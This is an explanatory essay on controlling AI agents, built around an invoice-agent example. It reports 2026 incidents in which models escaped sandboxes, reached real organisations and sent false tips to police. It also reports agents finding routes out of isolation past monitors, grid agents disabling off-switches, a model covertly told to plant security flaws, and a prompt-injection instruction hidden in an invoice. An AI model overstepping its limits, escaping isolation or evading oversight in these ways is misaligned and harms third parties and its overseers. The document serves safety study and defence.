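OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes how the company stopped running its most advanced models in research systems where they could execute code or use tools that could reach the internet, then decided task by task what could resume. It now requires stronger isolation for code that models write, and it has cut back programs' permanent permissions and removed shared services that might be vulnerable. It also extended its monitoring. If staff can't establish within 30 minutes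 that a top-priority alert is false, they are supposed to pause the activity.

On 20 September, a model in training used a configuration error to gain limited internet access and sent questions to a public chatbot. Diario TI's *OpenAI aísla de Internet el entrenamiento de sus modelos más avanzados* (2026) reports that monitoring flagged the behaviour in under 15 minutes and a person soon began to review it. But the automatic stop failed, and staff cancelled the run by hand about two and a half hours later. If the invoice agent makes its 1,000 payments over a ten-hour day, it would make 250 more payments during a delay of that length.

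Anthropic's cases vary more in seriousness. On 30 July it disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured security tests, according to Anadolu Agency. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) adds milder cases on real websites, some belonging to US government agencies. The company judges that these cases had minimal effect. In one, a model ran commands on a university's server after a scientific tool returned an error. In another, a model sent the police a tip containing invented information, and their system marked it as spam. The Tribune's *Anthropic restricts internet access in internal AI evaluations after Claude bypasses safeguards* describes both and says Anthropic has since restricted live internet access across its internal evaluations. Anthropic also built tools to detect and block such actions.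 They blocked every reported case, but the company already knew about those cases, so this is little evidence of how well the tools would block new ones.

AISI also had an incident, during a hacking evaluation in which it had deliberately given agents internet access because a real attacker would have it. In a small number of runs, the agents went beyond the task and acted against real people. According to *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), AISI paused its highest-risk tests, tightened internet access, added live monitoring and reconsidered how it designs evaluations. By 1 October it could resume most of the work.

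Less is public about the other two large developers, Meta and Google. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that Meta has also disclosed models reaching real organisations during tests. Engadget includes Google among the companies with reports of AI misbehaviour, a broader category than reaching real organisations.

Nobody can calculate a failure rate from these cases, because the developers have not said how many comparable runs stayed inside their limits. The number of known cases is also still rising as the developers search old records. By late October OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

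### The price of restriction

After the September incident, OpenAI suspended both the training of its most capable models and their use with tools inside the company. OpenAI said that training and internal use resumed on 1 October, according to the Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

OpenAI has not restored live internet access during training. According to ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026), the models now practise in what OpenAI calls an offline world, a stored copy of many web pages where they can search, browse and use applications. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026), OpenAI still holds that training without live access is the responsible approach.

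A model can learn to look things up using a stored copy of the web, but the copy goes out of date and can't show how a live website responds to a form that nobody has filled in before. OpenAI considers live access unnecessary for training and for most evaluations. Anthropic has given up some public evaluations and moved others offline. AISI's agents had internet access because a test of an attacker's abilities is less realistic without it.

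Restriction also takes time and computing power. In August, OpenAI wrote of "great cost and delays to frontier research" and said many tasks involving its next model were still on hold. It estimated that monitoring alone takes about 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models.

Removing every physical connection would cost more. In *OpenAI Cuts Off Frontier AI Models From Live Internet*, the former OpenAI researcher Steven Adler says that research teams would have to work at data centres around the world. He doubts that the extra security would justify the expense.

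The main drawback of restricting the invoice agent is the extra work for a clerk. The agent can't email a supplier about an odd charge, look up a new company in a public register or pay an invoice for more than $2,000. If 30 of 1,000 daily invoices need a person for one of these reasons, at five minutes each, the clerk spends two and a half hours a day on them. A company that resents this extra work will be tempted to loosen the restrictions.

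### Whether restriction holds as systems become more capable

The main argument for restriction is that the company doesn't have to know what the model is trying to do. The payment program refuses an unlisted account whatever the reason for the request. Testing and interpretability have to account for the possibility that a model behaves differently when it matters, but the payment program doesn't, because it never relies on the model's good behaviour. OpenAI gives a similar reason for depending on isolation during training, when it can't yet fully rely on a model's alignment (its tendency to behave as its developers intend).

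Critics reply that a barrier that holds one system may not hold a more capable one. For this reason, Bostrom regarded capability control as at best a temporary, auxiliary measure. Evidence from 2026 supports the worry. After the September incident, OpenAI had teams of its own agents look for weaknesses in its research systems. They found previously unknown flaws in widely used software, which allowed them to escape their isolation and reach the live internet. OpenAI had kept a few outside connections for measurements, logging and authentication, the technicians' channels that were easy to forget in the invoice agent's table. According to Business Standard, the agents found weaknesses in almost all of these connections.

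A small calculation shows how capability and the number of channels combine. Suppose an environment has n connections to the outside, and a system can find a usable flaw in each with probability q, independently of the others. The chance that it finds no way out is

(1 − q)ⁿ.

With 20 connections and q = 5%, the chance that none has a flaw the system can find is 36%. If a more capable system raises q to 20%, that chance falls to about 1%. With only five connections, the figures are 77% and 33%. Removing a connection therefore gives more lasting protection than strengthening it, because a more capable system may still find a flaw in a strengthened connection. In practice the flaws are not independent, since several connections may rely on the same faulty software, but having fewer connections still helps.

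Defenders can use capable systems too. OpenAI fixed the weaknesses its agents found and now reserves computing power to attack its own defences continuously. It says the agents found no route to the internet that they could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors. However, OpenAI was testing its own defences, the result covers only the cases tested, and "trivially" does not rule out harder routes. METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study the risks of advanced AI, separately found several new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems. OpenAI told them it had patched all those affecting its production safeguards, but The Straits Times reports that the two organisations had not verified the fixes.

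It is an open question whether better AI helps attack or defence more, but the answer probably depends on the task. A research agent that has to run arbitrary code on a large shared computer system needs many complicated channels, any of which could have flaws. The invoice agent's payments need only one small program with a few rules. A more intelligent model can't persuade that program to make an exception, and engineers may be able to prove that the program has no flaw to exploit.

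The report is different because a manager reads it. Better models will probably be more persuasive, and a person's susceptibility to persuasion can't be patched like a software flaw. The company can shorten the report, require a fixed format or stop the manager from acting on it without a second person's approval, but each also makes the report less useful.

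## Limiting how much the system changes and how hard it optimises

Permissions suit the invoice agent because its useful actions fit on a short list. A cleaning robot, or an agent that maintains a company's whole computer system, needs more freedom, and nobody can list in advance everything it should leave alone. Researchers have proposed two general limits for such systems. An *impact measure* lowers the system's score for changing the world more than its task requires. A *quantilizer* limits how hard the system searches for the best-scoring action, because the highest scores often belong to actions the designer never considered. Both are rules for choosing actions, so they only help if training produces a model that follows them.

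### Subtracting a penalty for impact

Armstrong and Levinstein (2017), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, give the AI the goal of maximising

U = u − μR,

where u is its score on the task, R is the size of its impact and μ is the weight on impact. They put an upper limit on u but none on R, so that success at the task can never pay for an enormous impact.

They measure impact against the world in which nobody ever switched the AI on. To give that world a definite probability, they imagine that the switch-on signal travels along a wire with a tiny chance of failing. Let X be the event that the signal arrives and ¬X the event that it doesn't.

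Every action changes something, if only the position of some atoms, and small changes can grow. If the AI serves breakfast to an undecided voter, it might swing a close election. Armstrong and Levinstein don't want to count that as high impact, because nobody could have predicted it, so they compare probabilities calculated beforehand. In one version, the designer describes the world with millions or billions of varied facts, such as the air pressure in Dhaka and closing prices in Shanghai, and

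R = the maximum over w of |P(w | X) − P(w | ¬X)|,

where w is any combination of values for those facts. They hope that an AI could not take over the world without disturbing many of these facts, even though none of them mentions a takeover.

This formula can miss large changes because, with so many facts, every exact combination is very improbable whether the AI is on or off. Suppose there are only 100 facts, each as random as a coin toss, and the AI fixes the outcome of half of them. No combination then has a probability above about one in 10¹⁵, so R is close to zero despite the large change. Armstrong and Levinstein offer the formula only as something that could work, and they list alternatives, such as measuring how much evidence a later observer would need to detect that the AI had ever existed. In *Low-impact agency*, a 2023 review of such proposals, Naiff and Goel still call a formal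 definition of low impact elusive.

The penalty can also stop the AI from doing the good it was meant to do. A useful report changes what the manager does, which counts as an impact. Armstrong and Levinstein suggest leaving the AI's message out of R, so that the penalty covers only the AI's other effects. They acknowledge that the message can still be dangerous. A low-impact invoice agent could therefore mislead its manager without being penalised.

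They also suggest dividing a task between two AIs. For example, one AI could calculate the horizontal aim of a laser meant to deflect an asteroid, and the other the vertical aim. Each evaluates only worlds in which the other is switched off. In those worlds the laser misses, so giving the right number has little impact. The method fails if either AI can detect that the other is running. The same effect could be dangerous, since many low-impact AIs could have a large impact together.

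### A vase on a grid

Later researchers built measures that a program can calculate, at least in a tiny world. One example is a grid with two rows and three columns. The agent starts at the top left, its goal is at the top right, and a vase stands between them. The agent earns 10 points for reaching the goal and loses 1 for each step. Walking straight through takes two steps, breaks the vase and earns 8 points. Going round through the bottom row takes four steps and earns 6. An agent that maximises points breaks the vase, because the designer forgot to include a penalty for breaking it.

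If the only fact that matters is whether the vase is whole, Armstrong and Levinstein's R is 1 for the straight path and 0 for the other. But that requires the designer to think of the vase. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, avoid this by counting the situations that the agent can still bring about. Their measure, *relative reachability*, is

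d = (1/N) × the sum over all states s of max(0, R(b; s) − R(c; s)).

A state is a complete description of the grid, and N is the number of states. The current state c is compared with a *baseline* state b. In the simplest version, R(b; s) is 1 if the agent can get from b to s and 0 if it can't. Another version discounts R for each step needed to get from b to s.

This grid has 11 states: five with the vase whole, because the agent can't stand in the vase's square, and six with it broken. The agent can reach all 11 before the vase breaks but only six afterwards, so the penalty for breaking it is 5/11, or about 0.45. Going round the vase incurs no penalty. If the designer gives the penalty a weight of 5 and applies it once, the straight path earns 8 − 2.3 = 5.7 points, so the agent goes round instead and earns 6.

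A simpler measure depends only on whether the agent could return to the baseline state. It reaches its maximum at the first irreversible change, so an agent that has broken one vase can break a hundred more without further penalty. The relative reachability penalty keeps rising as more vases break, but by less each time. If the states differ only in which vases are whole, breaking one vase makes half of the states unreachable, and breaking two makes three quarters unreachable. Without discounting, the penalty for breaking a hundred vases is therefore only about twice the penalty for breaking one.

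Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, measure the agent's ability to achieve other goals. They reason that designers will notice mistakes and correct the goal, so the agent should stay able to pursue the corrected one. Nobody knows in advance what it will be, but a broken vase gets in the way of every goal that involves vases. Their method, *attainable utility preservation* (AUP), gives action a in state s the penalty

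the sum over i of |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, nothing)|,

where Qᵢ(s, a) is how well the agent could do at another goal i if it took action a and then pursued i as well as possible.

Suppose the designer picks three other goals, and reaching a square is worth 0.9 raised to the number of steps needed. These are the values after the agent's first move.

| First move | Keep the vase whole | Reach bottom left | Reach bottom right |
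|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 1 | 0.9 | 0.729 |
| Step right, breaking the vase | 0 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| Step down | 1 | 1 | 0.81 |

Stepping right has a penalty of 1 + 0.09 + 0.081 = 1.171, and stepping down has one of 0.1 + 0.081 = 0.181. Over the whole journey, the penalties add up to about 1.34 for the straight path and 0.74 for the detour. With a weight below 3.3, the agent breaks the vase. Between 3.3 and 8.1 it goes round, and above 8.1 it stays where it is, because the penalty exceeds anything it could earn. (Turner and colleagues also divide the penalty by the agent's total ability when it does nothing, which makes weights easier to compare between tasks.)

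The designer therefore has to find the right range for the weight. Armstrong and Levinstein consider starting with a very high weight and lowering it until the AI does something useful. They warn that the useful range may be so narrow that one reduction takes the AI from doing nothing to doing something dangerous.

AUP penalises gains in ability as well as losses. Turner and colleagues chose this because an agent that disables its off-switch becomes better able to pursue almost any goal, and a penalty on losses alone would not discourage that. Krakovna and colleagues point out that penalising gains can also discourage improvements that people want.

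### Choosing the baseline

The most obvious baseline is the state in which the agent started. This works if only the agent changes things, but other people also act. In one of Krakovna and colleagues' examples, a conveyor belt carries sushi to a hungry customer. Eating the sushi would make the starting state impossible to restore, so the agent lowers its penalty by taking the sushi away before the customer can eat it. An invoice agent with this baseline might try to stop staff from closing a supplier's account.

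A better baseline might be the state the world would be in if the agent had done nothing from the start. The customer would have eaten the sushi anyway, so the agent has no reason to interfere. But this baseline can give the agent a reason to undo its own work. Suppose the agent earns 10 points for lifting a vase off a belt before the vase falls and breaks. Because the vase would have broken without the agent, the agent then loses 1 point for each step the vase stays intact. With 15 steps left, it does best to collect its 10 points and put the vase back on the belt. Similarly, an invoice agent that earned points for stopping a $900 double payment might later overpay the same supplier by $900.

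*Stepwise inaction* compares each action with doing nothing at that step only. The agent receives the penalty for rescuing the vase once, when it acts, and gains nothing by undoing the rescue later.

This baseline can miss delayed effects. When an agent puts a vase on the belt, the vase is still whole, and by the time it breaks, the damage is part of the baseline. Turner and colleagues calculate this error for an off-switch that will end the agent's run unless the agent disables it within two steps. If the only other goal is to stay on, and the discount is 0.996 per step, disabling the switch at the first step has a penalty of 1, whereas a comparison with actually being off would give 250. The penalty is so low because an agent that does nothing for one step can still disable the switch at the next. The remedy is to simulate several more steps of inaction after both choices and compare the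 results.

Doing nothing can also cause harm. If a car's driver does nothing on a winding road, the car crashes. An agent driving that car would not be penalised for spilling coffee in it if its effects were measured against doing nothing, because the crash would have spilled the coffee too. "Keep following the road" would be a better baseline, but the designer would have to work out a suitable baseline for each task.

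### Results in small grid worlds

Krakovna and colleagues tested these choices on small grids with agents that learned by trial and error. In a third test, the agent had to move a box out of its way without pushing it into a corner, where it would be stuck permanently. The table gives the results for relative reachability and attainable utility.

| Test | Compared with the start | Compared with never acting | Compared with not acting at this step |
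|---|---|---|---|
| Sushi | Takes it from the customer | Leaves it alone | Leaves it alone |
| Vase on a belt | Saves it | Most versions put it back | Saves it |
| Box | Keeps it out of the corner | Keeps it out of the corner | Keeps it out of the corner |

The simpler measure, whether the agent could return to the baseline, failed the box test with all three baselines. Pushing the box in either direction was irreversible, so the measure gave both the maximum penalty.

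On a scale where 1 is ideal behaviour, an agent with no penalty scored 0.8 on the sushi test and 0.98 on the vase test, so the bad behaviour in those tests came mainly from the penalty. The penalty fixed a problem only in the box test, where the agent without it scored 0. Krakovna and colleagues also chose the penalty's weight for each test by trying eight values and keeping the one with the best true performance, but a designer who could measure true performance would have little need for an impact measure.

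Turner and colleagues tested agents on five grids. An ordinary agent failed three of them because it pushed a crate into a corner, bumped into a person and disabled its off-switch. An agent using attainable utility preservation (AUP) with stepwise comparisons and simulated inaction passed all five. An agent using relative reachability, with never acting as the baseline, disabled the off-switch and put a rescued vase back on its conveyor belt. An AUP agent that learned without a model of the grid also disabled the off-switch, because it could not simulate the delayed effects.

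The other goals in these tests were random. The standard number was 30, but as few as five were enough in one grid. This supports the idea that abilities to achieve different goals tend to rise and fall together. But the agents that planned ahead had perfect models of their grids, and no company has such a model of its suppliers. Krakovna and colleagues say that exact relative reachability is impractical beyond simple grids. The calculation compares every pair of states, and a world with only 40 yes-or-no facts has about a trillion states.

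### Picking at random from the best actions

Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies AI risk, proposed quantilizers, which need no measure of impact, in a 2016 workshop paper. The designer supplies a *trusted distribution* D, which gives the probability that somebody trustworthy, such as an experienced clerk, would take each action. A q-quantilizer ranks the actions by score, keeps the top-scoring ones that together make up a fraction q of D's probability, and picks one of them at random, weighted by its probability under D. If q is 0.01, the agent always acts as the clerk does in the best-scoring 1% of cases.

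Keeping only a fraction q multiplies the probability of each remaining action by 1/q, and every other action gets probability zero. No action therefore becomes more than 1/q times as likely as it was under D. If the harm c(a) of an action is never negative, then

expected harm of the quantilizer ≤ (1/q) × expected harm under D.

Suppose the clerk causes a disaster once in a million choices. In the worst case, all the disastrous actions are among the top-scoring 1%, so the quantilizer causes a disaster once in 10,000 choices. An agent that always takes the best-scoring action could cause one every time. The quantilizer's bound holds even if nobody can say what a disaster would look like. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) reports Taylor's result that quantilizing is the best strategy that keeps harm this low.

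Quantilizing lowers the system's score. If the scores of the clerk's actions follow a bell curve, the average in the top 10% is about 1.8 standard deviations above the clerk's average. In the top 1% it is 2.7, and in the top 0.1% it is 3.4. Each of these three increases multiplies the bound on harm by ten. The quantilizer also can't use a method that the clerk would never use, however good it is.

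*Embedded Agency* (2019) compares quantilizing to picking at random from a large heap of apples with one rotten apple in it. It also raises the question of where trusted distributions come from. A company could train a model to imitate its clerks, but the model's own mistakes would then be part of the trusted distribution, D. Confirming that the risk is as low as one in a million would again take about three million trials without a failure. MIRI adds that quantilizers do badly when ordinary actions often turn out very well or very badly, because the risk under D is then already high.

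### Why a long series of choices weakens the bound

The quantilizer's bound applies to each choice separately. At 1,000 payments a day, the clerk in this example causes a disaster about once every 1,000 days, while the bound allows the quantilizer to cause one every ten days.

A quantilizer can increase the risk much more when harm depends on a combination of choices. Suppose a fraud requires ten particular payments, and the clerk makes each with probability 1%, independently of the others. The clerk would complete the fraud once in 10²⁰ attempts on average. If each of those payments is also the top-scoring 1% of the clerk's choices, a 0.01-quantilizer makes all ten every time. Each step multiplies the probability by 100, so ten steps multiply it by 100¹⁰.

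The company could instead quantilize whole days, picking at random from the best 1% of daily plans. The factor stays at 100 for the whole day, but most of the benefit disappears. If the scores of 1,000 payments are independent, the best 1% of days beat the average by only about 0.08 standard deviations per payment, compared with 2.7 when the agent quantilizes each payment separately. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends the method to sequences of decisions and gives an efficient algorithm, but it generalises the case in which costs at different steps are independent, and the ten-payment fraud violates that assumption.

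### Tests of quantilizers

*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks with flawed scores. One task was to make a one-legged robot hop forward, but the score measured how far the robot leaned, so an agent trained to maximise it fell over. The others were driving a car out of a valley and playing video pinball, where an agent could trap the ball between two bumpers to collect points indefinitely. In all three, the quantilizers did better at the real task than the agent that maximised the score.

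The quantilizers did less well against plain imitation of the human players. On the hopping task, a quantilizer that learned from the best 1% of 3,835 demonstrations (about 38) clearly beat imitation. On the other two tasks, the quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation. Pinball was the only task in which the theoretical guarantee applied. Carey shows that the guarantee requires a limit on how much the score can understate an action's true value. The guarantee also covers only exact quantilizers, and these were networks trained on a limited number of examples.

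*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, predicts that weakening optimisation in general will significantly reduce performance, because the limit applies to good plans as much as bad ones, and describes the method as unlikely to be worthwhile. It gives more support to limiting how far ahead training rewards an agent for planning. It cites a 2025 experiment by Farquhar and colleagues in which this limit, combined with approval of individual steps, prevented language-model agents from using multi-step plans to exploit flawed rewards.

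### Language-model agents

Little work from 2025 or 2026 applies impact measures or quantilizers directly to language-model agents, but developers commonly use a technique distantly related to quantilizing. Training from human feedback usually includes a penalty for moving away from the original model's behaviour, as a commenter points out in the forum discussion *Explained simply quantilizers*. This penalty uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, an average of the logarithm of how much more likely each output has become.

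A limit on average divergence from a trusted distribution gives much weaker protection than a cap on how much more likely each action can become. A 0.01-quantilizer has a KL divergence of at most ln 100, or about 4.6, from its trusted distribution, and it can raise the probability of a one-in-a-million disaster to at most one in 10,000. A model restricted only to a KL divergence of 4.6 could raise that probability to about 38%.

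The most direct descendant of AUP comes from Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*. Their agent proposes several actions and scores each for usefulness. Weaker models, acting as overseers, score the same actions and a harmless baseline action. The software chooses the action with the highest value of

usefulness − λ × (total difference between the overseers' scores for it and for the baseline).

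The sum has the same form as AUP's penalty, but it uses the overseers' opinions instead of the agent's ability to achieve other goals. It therefore doesn't measure impact in the original sense, and nobody has to list the states of the world.

The method also sets the weight λ automatically. The company chooses a target rate of harmful actions, say 5%. In the coding test, each harmful action raises λ by 0.285 and each harmless one lowers it by 0.015. It therefore takes 19 harmless actions to offset a harmful one, so in the long run at most 5% of actions are harmful. Overman and Bayati prove this for any sequence of situations, even one an opponent chooses. The proof assumes that the baseline is harmless and that the overseers' total score for every other action differs from their score for the baseline.

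The researchers tested the method on 300 real software problems. The agent, Claude Sonnet 4.6, wrote a minimal, a medium and a thorough solution to each. About half the time, the researchers secretly told the agent to hide a security flaw in the thorough solution. Ten runs of a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, acted as overseers.

| Rule | Chosen solution had a hidden flaw | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|
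| Always the minimal solution | 0% | 12.0% |
| Target of 5% | 5.0% | 14.3% |
| Target of 10% | 9.7% | 15.3% |
| Target of 25% | 21.0% | 19.7% |
| No penalty | 55.0% | 29.0% |

The method kept close to its targets, but with a 5% target the agent solved only 2.3 percentage points more problems than with minimal solutions, out of a possible gain of 17 points. One likely reason is that the penalty, like AUP's, counts differences in both directions, so a solution's penalty also rises when an overseer thinks it is much better than the minimal one. In a text adventure game, by contrast, a 15% target reduced the rate of ethical violations from 21.5% to 12.7% without lowering the agent's game score.

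Overman and Bayati acknowledge that controlling a long-run rate is a poor way to prevent very rare catastrophes. The software also needs feedback on whether each action did harm, which is easy to get for payments to unlisted accounts but not for misleading reports.

Other developers single out actions that are hard to reverse, without calculating an overall impact. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) describes POLAR, a 2026 system that blocks an agent's requests to take such actions. The paper also describes the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting models to tools, which lets a tool's provider label it as read-only or destructive. Under the standard, these labels are only hints. Blocking every hard-to-reverse action would not suit the invoice agent, because many of the payments it is meant to make are hard to get back.

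## Checking every action at the boundary, with proof

Impact penalties and quantilizers only help if the model follows them. The payment program that refuses unlisted accounts works however the model behaves, and it is short enough to prove correct. A company that relies on such a program combines restriction with proof. The proof covers the software that allows or blocks the model's actions, not the model itself.

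This software can predict what an action might lead to and block the action if the result could be harmful, or it can just check the action against fixed rules. Prediction can catch harms that appear several steps later, but it requires a world model.

### Shields

In reinforcement learning, a system learns by trial and error which actions earn the highest score, and it may try harmful ones while learning. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017), Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues proposed a *shield*, a program that lets through only safe actions. Engineers calculate the shield in advance from a safety specification and a simple model of the world.

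A smaller version of their water-tank example shows the calculation. The tank holds 7 litres and must neither overflow nor run dry, so the safe levels are 1 to 7. The controller can wait or open the valve. If it waits, the level falls by 0 or 1 litre in the next second. If it opens the valve, the valve stays open for two seconds and the level rises by 0, 1 or 2 litres in each second. A state consists of the level and whether the valve will stay open for another second.

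The calculation works backwards from failure:

1. Mark every state in which the tank is empty or overflowing.
2. Mark every state in which no available choice is certain to avoid the marked states. If the valve has a second to run at 6 or 7 litres, the tank may overflow and the controller can do nothing about it, so both states get a mark.
3. Repeat step 2 until it adds no marks. At 4 litres, opening the valve could lead to a marked state, but waiting couldn't, so this state stays unmarked. The calculation ends here.
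4. Allow an action only if none of its possible results is marked.

| Level in litres | Wait | Open the valve |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Refused | Allowed |
| 2 or 3 | Allowed | Allowed |
| 4 to 7 | Allowed | Refused |

At 4 or 5 litres, the tank can't overflow during the first second. A filter that checked only one second ahead would therefore open the valve, and the tank might overflow a second later.

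The tank in the original example holds 100 litres, and its valve must keep each setting for at least three seconds. The calculation covers 602 states. The resulting shield prevents the valve from opening when the tank holds more than 93 litres, because three seconds could add 6 litres. When the level gets too low, it keeps the valve open until the tank holds 4 litres, because three seconds with the valve closed could drain 3 litres.

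Alshiekh and colleagues prove that the system never violates the specification as long as the world behaves as the world model allows. They also prove that the shield blocks an action only if it could lead to a violation in some world that fits the model. Neither proof depends on how the learner works, so engineers can put a shield around an already trained network. They have to leave the shield on, because the network may never learn to avoid the actions the shield corrects.

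Suppose the valve in the small tank can actually add 3 litres a second, more than the world model allows. The shield still lets the controller open it at 3 litres, and the tank may overflow. The proof doesn't cover this case, because the calculation counts any behaviour outside the world model as a success for the shield.

Engineers can allow for a faster flow, but the shield then refuses more actions. If the world model allows up to 3 litres a second, the shield opens the valve only at 1 litre. If it allows up to 4, no level is safe. Both choices could fail at 1 litre, which makes waiting at 2 litres unsafe, then waiting at 3, and so on up to the top.

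A shield for the invoice agent could stop the company from overdrawing its bank account. For example, it would refuse a payment on Monday that might leave too little money for Friday's wages. The company would need to know the least money it could receive by Friday, which an accountant can estimate.

### Bounding harm when the right world model is unknown

In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) studied a filter that keeps many candidate theories of the world instead of one. Each theory starts with a probability, called its *prior*. As data arrive, software raises the probability of theories that predicted the data well and lowers that of the others. The updated probability is called the theory's *posterior*. Each theory also gives a probability that a proposed action will do harm.

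Suppose a supplier has asked for payment and the filter has three theories, with invented figures.

| Theory | Posterior | Chance of harm if the agent pays |
|---|---|---|
| The supplier is honest and careful | 90% | 0.1% |
| The supplier's staff are careless with passwords | 8% | 5% |
| A fraudster controls the supplier's account | 2% | 60% |

The average chance of harm, weighted by the posteriors, is about 1.7%, which is too low by a factor of 35 if the fraudster theory is true. The filter therefore sets its bound to the highest chance of harm under any theory that is still plausible. It ranks the theories from highest to lowest posterior and counts a theory as plausible if its posterior is at least a fraction α of the combined posterior of that theory and all those ranked above it. If α is 5%, the filter drops the fraudster theory and the bound is 5%, but if α is 1%, it keeps the theory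 and the bound is 60%.

Bengio and colleagues prove that this works if α is small enough. Let P be the prior of the true theory and δ the chance of error that the company accepts. If

α < δP,

then with probability at least 1 − δ, the filter never drops the true theory, however long it runs. The true chance of harm is then never above the bound. The reason is that data generated by the true theory rarely count heavily against it. The chance that its posterior ever falls below δP is at most δ.

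If the true theory started at 20% and the company wants 95% confidence, α must be below 1%. The filter then has to keep the fraudster theory and will refuse the payment. If the true theory started at one in a million, α must be below 5 in 100 million, and a theory that hardly anyone believes could block a payment.

Bengio and colleagues prove another result for data drawn independently from one distribution. Once there is enough data, the theory with the highest product of posterior probability and chance of harm gives a valid bound. Their proof doesn't establish how much data is needed, and they consider the independence assumption unrealistic.

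The theorem that doesn't require independence makes other strong assumptions. The true theory must be on the list, though nobody could write an exact theory of how suppliers and fraudsters behave. The software must also calculate the posteriors exactly, which is usually far too slow, so a practical filter would use a neural network to estimate them. Bengio and colleagues ask how to keep an agent from learning to find loopholes in such an estimate.

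The theories must also connect the data to harm, which is difficult for the invoice agent's report. One theory might predict when a report misleads the manager, and another when the manager notices being misled. If the data are the manager's complaints, both theories can fit them equally well until a report misleads the manager without the manager noticing. After that, the second theory fits the data better, even though it is the wrong one for predicting harm. Bengio and colleagues discuss the same problem for any mechanism that records harm, and suggest treating interference with the record as a harm in itself.

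They tested the filter in a simulated game with ten actions. One of 1,024 possible theories determined the rewards, and an unusually large reward caused an explosion that ended the game. Over 10,000 games, a filter with a very small α refused almost every action, so explosions were rare, but it earned little reward. With α close to 1, it refused few actions and explosions were frequent. At values in between, it did about as well as a filter that used the average chance of harm. A 95% guarantee in this game requires α to be below about 0.00005, well into the range where the filter refuses almost everything.

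Risks also add up over many actions, as they did with the daily payment guarantees. If each action in a game has a 10% chance of causing an explosion, about 93% of 25-action games will end in an explosion.

Later work developed the predictor. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) proposed a "Scientist AI" that estimates the probability that another AI's action will do harm and blocks the action if that probability exceeds a threshold. But a predictor with aims of its own could deliberately understate the risk. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026), Bengio, Richardson and colleagues propose to guard against this by never rewarding the predictor in training for the effects of its predictions. They prove that, under their assumptions, training is unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor, because such a predictor would have to understate harm in a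 coordinated way across many questions, and nothing in its training would favour that pattern.

If its assumptions hold, this theorem addresses deliberate understatement, but it doesn't cover honest mistakes caused by too little data, so the company still needs data that reveal the relevant hazards. The theorem measures harm by what the predictor should conclude from its data, not by what is true. The paper sets requirements for preparing the data but doesn't give a complete algorithm for meeting them.

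### Following trusted and untrusted data

A filter that makes no predictions can't detect a dishonest supplier, but it can track where information came from. This helps against *prompt injection*, in which an attacker hides instructions in something the agent reads. Language models are vulnerable because their instructions and data arrive in a single stream of tokens, as *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) explains. A model may therefore treat the sentence "Pay the balance to this new account" in an invoice as an instruction.

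Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues introduced a defence called CaMeL in 2025. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) describes how it works and where it leaks. CaMeL divides the work between two models. A privileged model reads the user's request and writes a program to carry it out, but never reads untrusted data directly. A quarantined model reads the untrusted data and returns values such as an amount or a date, but can't use tools.

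For the invoice agent, the privileged model might write a program that opens each invoice, uses the quarantined model to extract the supplier's name and the amount, looks up the supplier's account in the company's list and pays it. An instruction hidden in an invoice reaches only the quarantined model. It can make that model return a false amount but can't add a step to the program.

CaMeL also attaches a label to every value and checks the labels before each use of a tool, a method called *information-flow control*. *SPA* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of label. Confidentiality labels record how secret a value is, so that secrets don't reach people who shouldn't have them. Integrity labels record how much to trust a value, so that untrusted data don't determine sensitive actions. When a program combines values, the result takes the stricter label. If an account number came from an invoice,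 it stays labeled as untrusted even after the quarantined model copies it into a table, so the payment tool can reject it.

The company still has to write the rules for each tool. If the payment tool refused untrusted amounts as well as untrusted accounts, the agent couldn't pay any invoice, because the amounts come from the invoices. But if the tool accepts untrusted amounts, a supplier can overcharge the company.

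### What CaMeL costs and where it leaks

Garby and colleagues ran CaMeL on the banking part of AgentDojo, a benchmark that gives agents ordinary tasks and attacks them with injected instructions. With its policy checks on, CaMeL completed 18 of 48 attempts (37.5%) with each of the two models tested. Without the checks, it completed about twice as many. This comparison measures only how the checks affect task completion, because both versions keep CaMeL's separation between two models and neither is an undefended agent. CaMeL blocked every attack in the runs that finished with the checks on, but some attacks succeeded with them off.

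The benchmark combines 16 tasks with nine attacks to make 144 pairs. In 97 of them, the attack needs a tool that a program written for the task would never use, so separating the models is usually enough to stop it. Garby and colleagues found an exception in a task that told the agent to follow the instructions in a file. The privileged model wrote a program that called the matching tool for each instruction in the file, so the attacker could again use every tool.

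CaMeL has no proof that its labels are always right, and Garby and colleagues give an example in which a label is wrong. A program sets a public variable, "rich", to "yes". It changes the variable to "no" if a customer's secret balance is low, then sends an email if "rich" is still "yes". When the balance is low, CaMeL marks the variable as secret because the change depended on a secret. When the balance is high, the program doesn't change the variable, so its label stays public and the email goes out, revealing that the customer is rich.

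Garby and colleagues built an alternative in Lean. They prove that changing the secret data can't change the probabilities of anything an outsider sees, except whether the program finishes. A similar theorem covers the effect of untrusted data on trusted results. A program can mark an untrusted value as trusted, but only in an explicit step that a reviewer can find.

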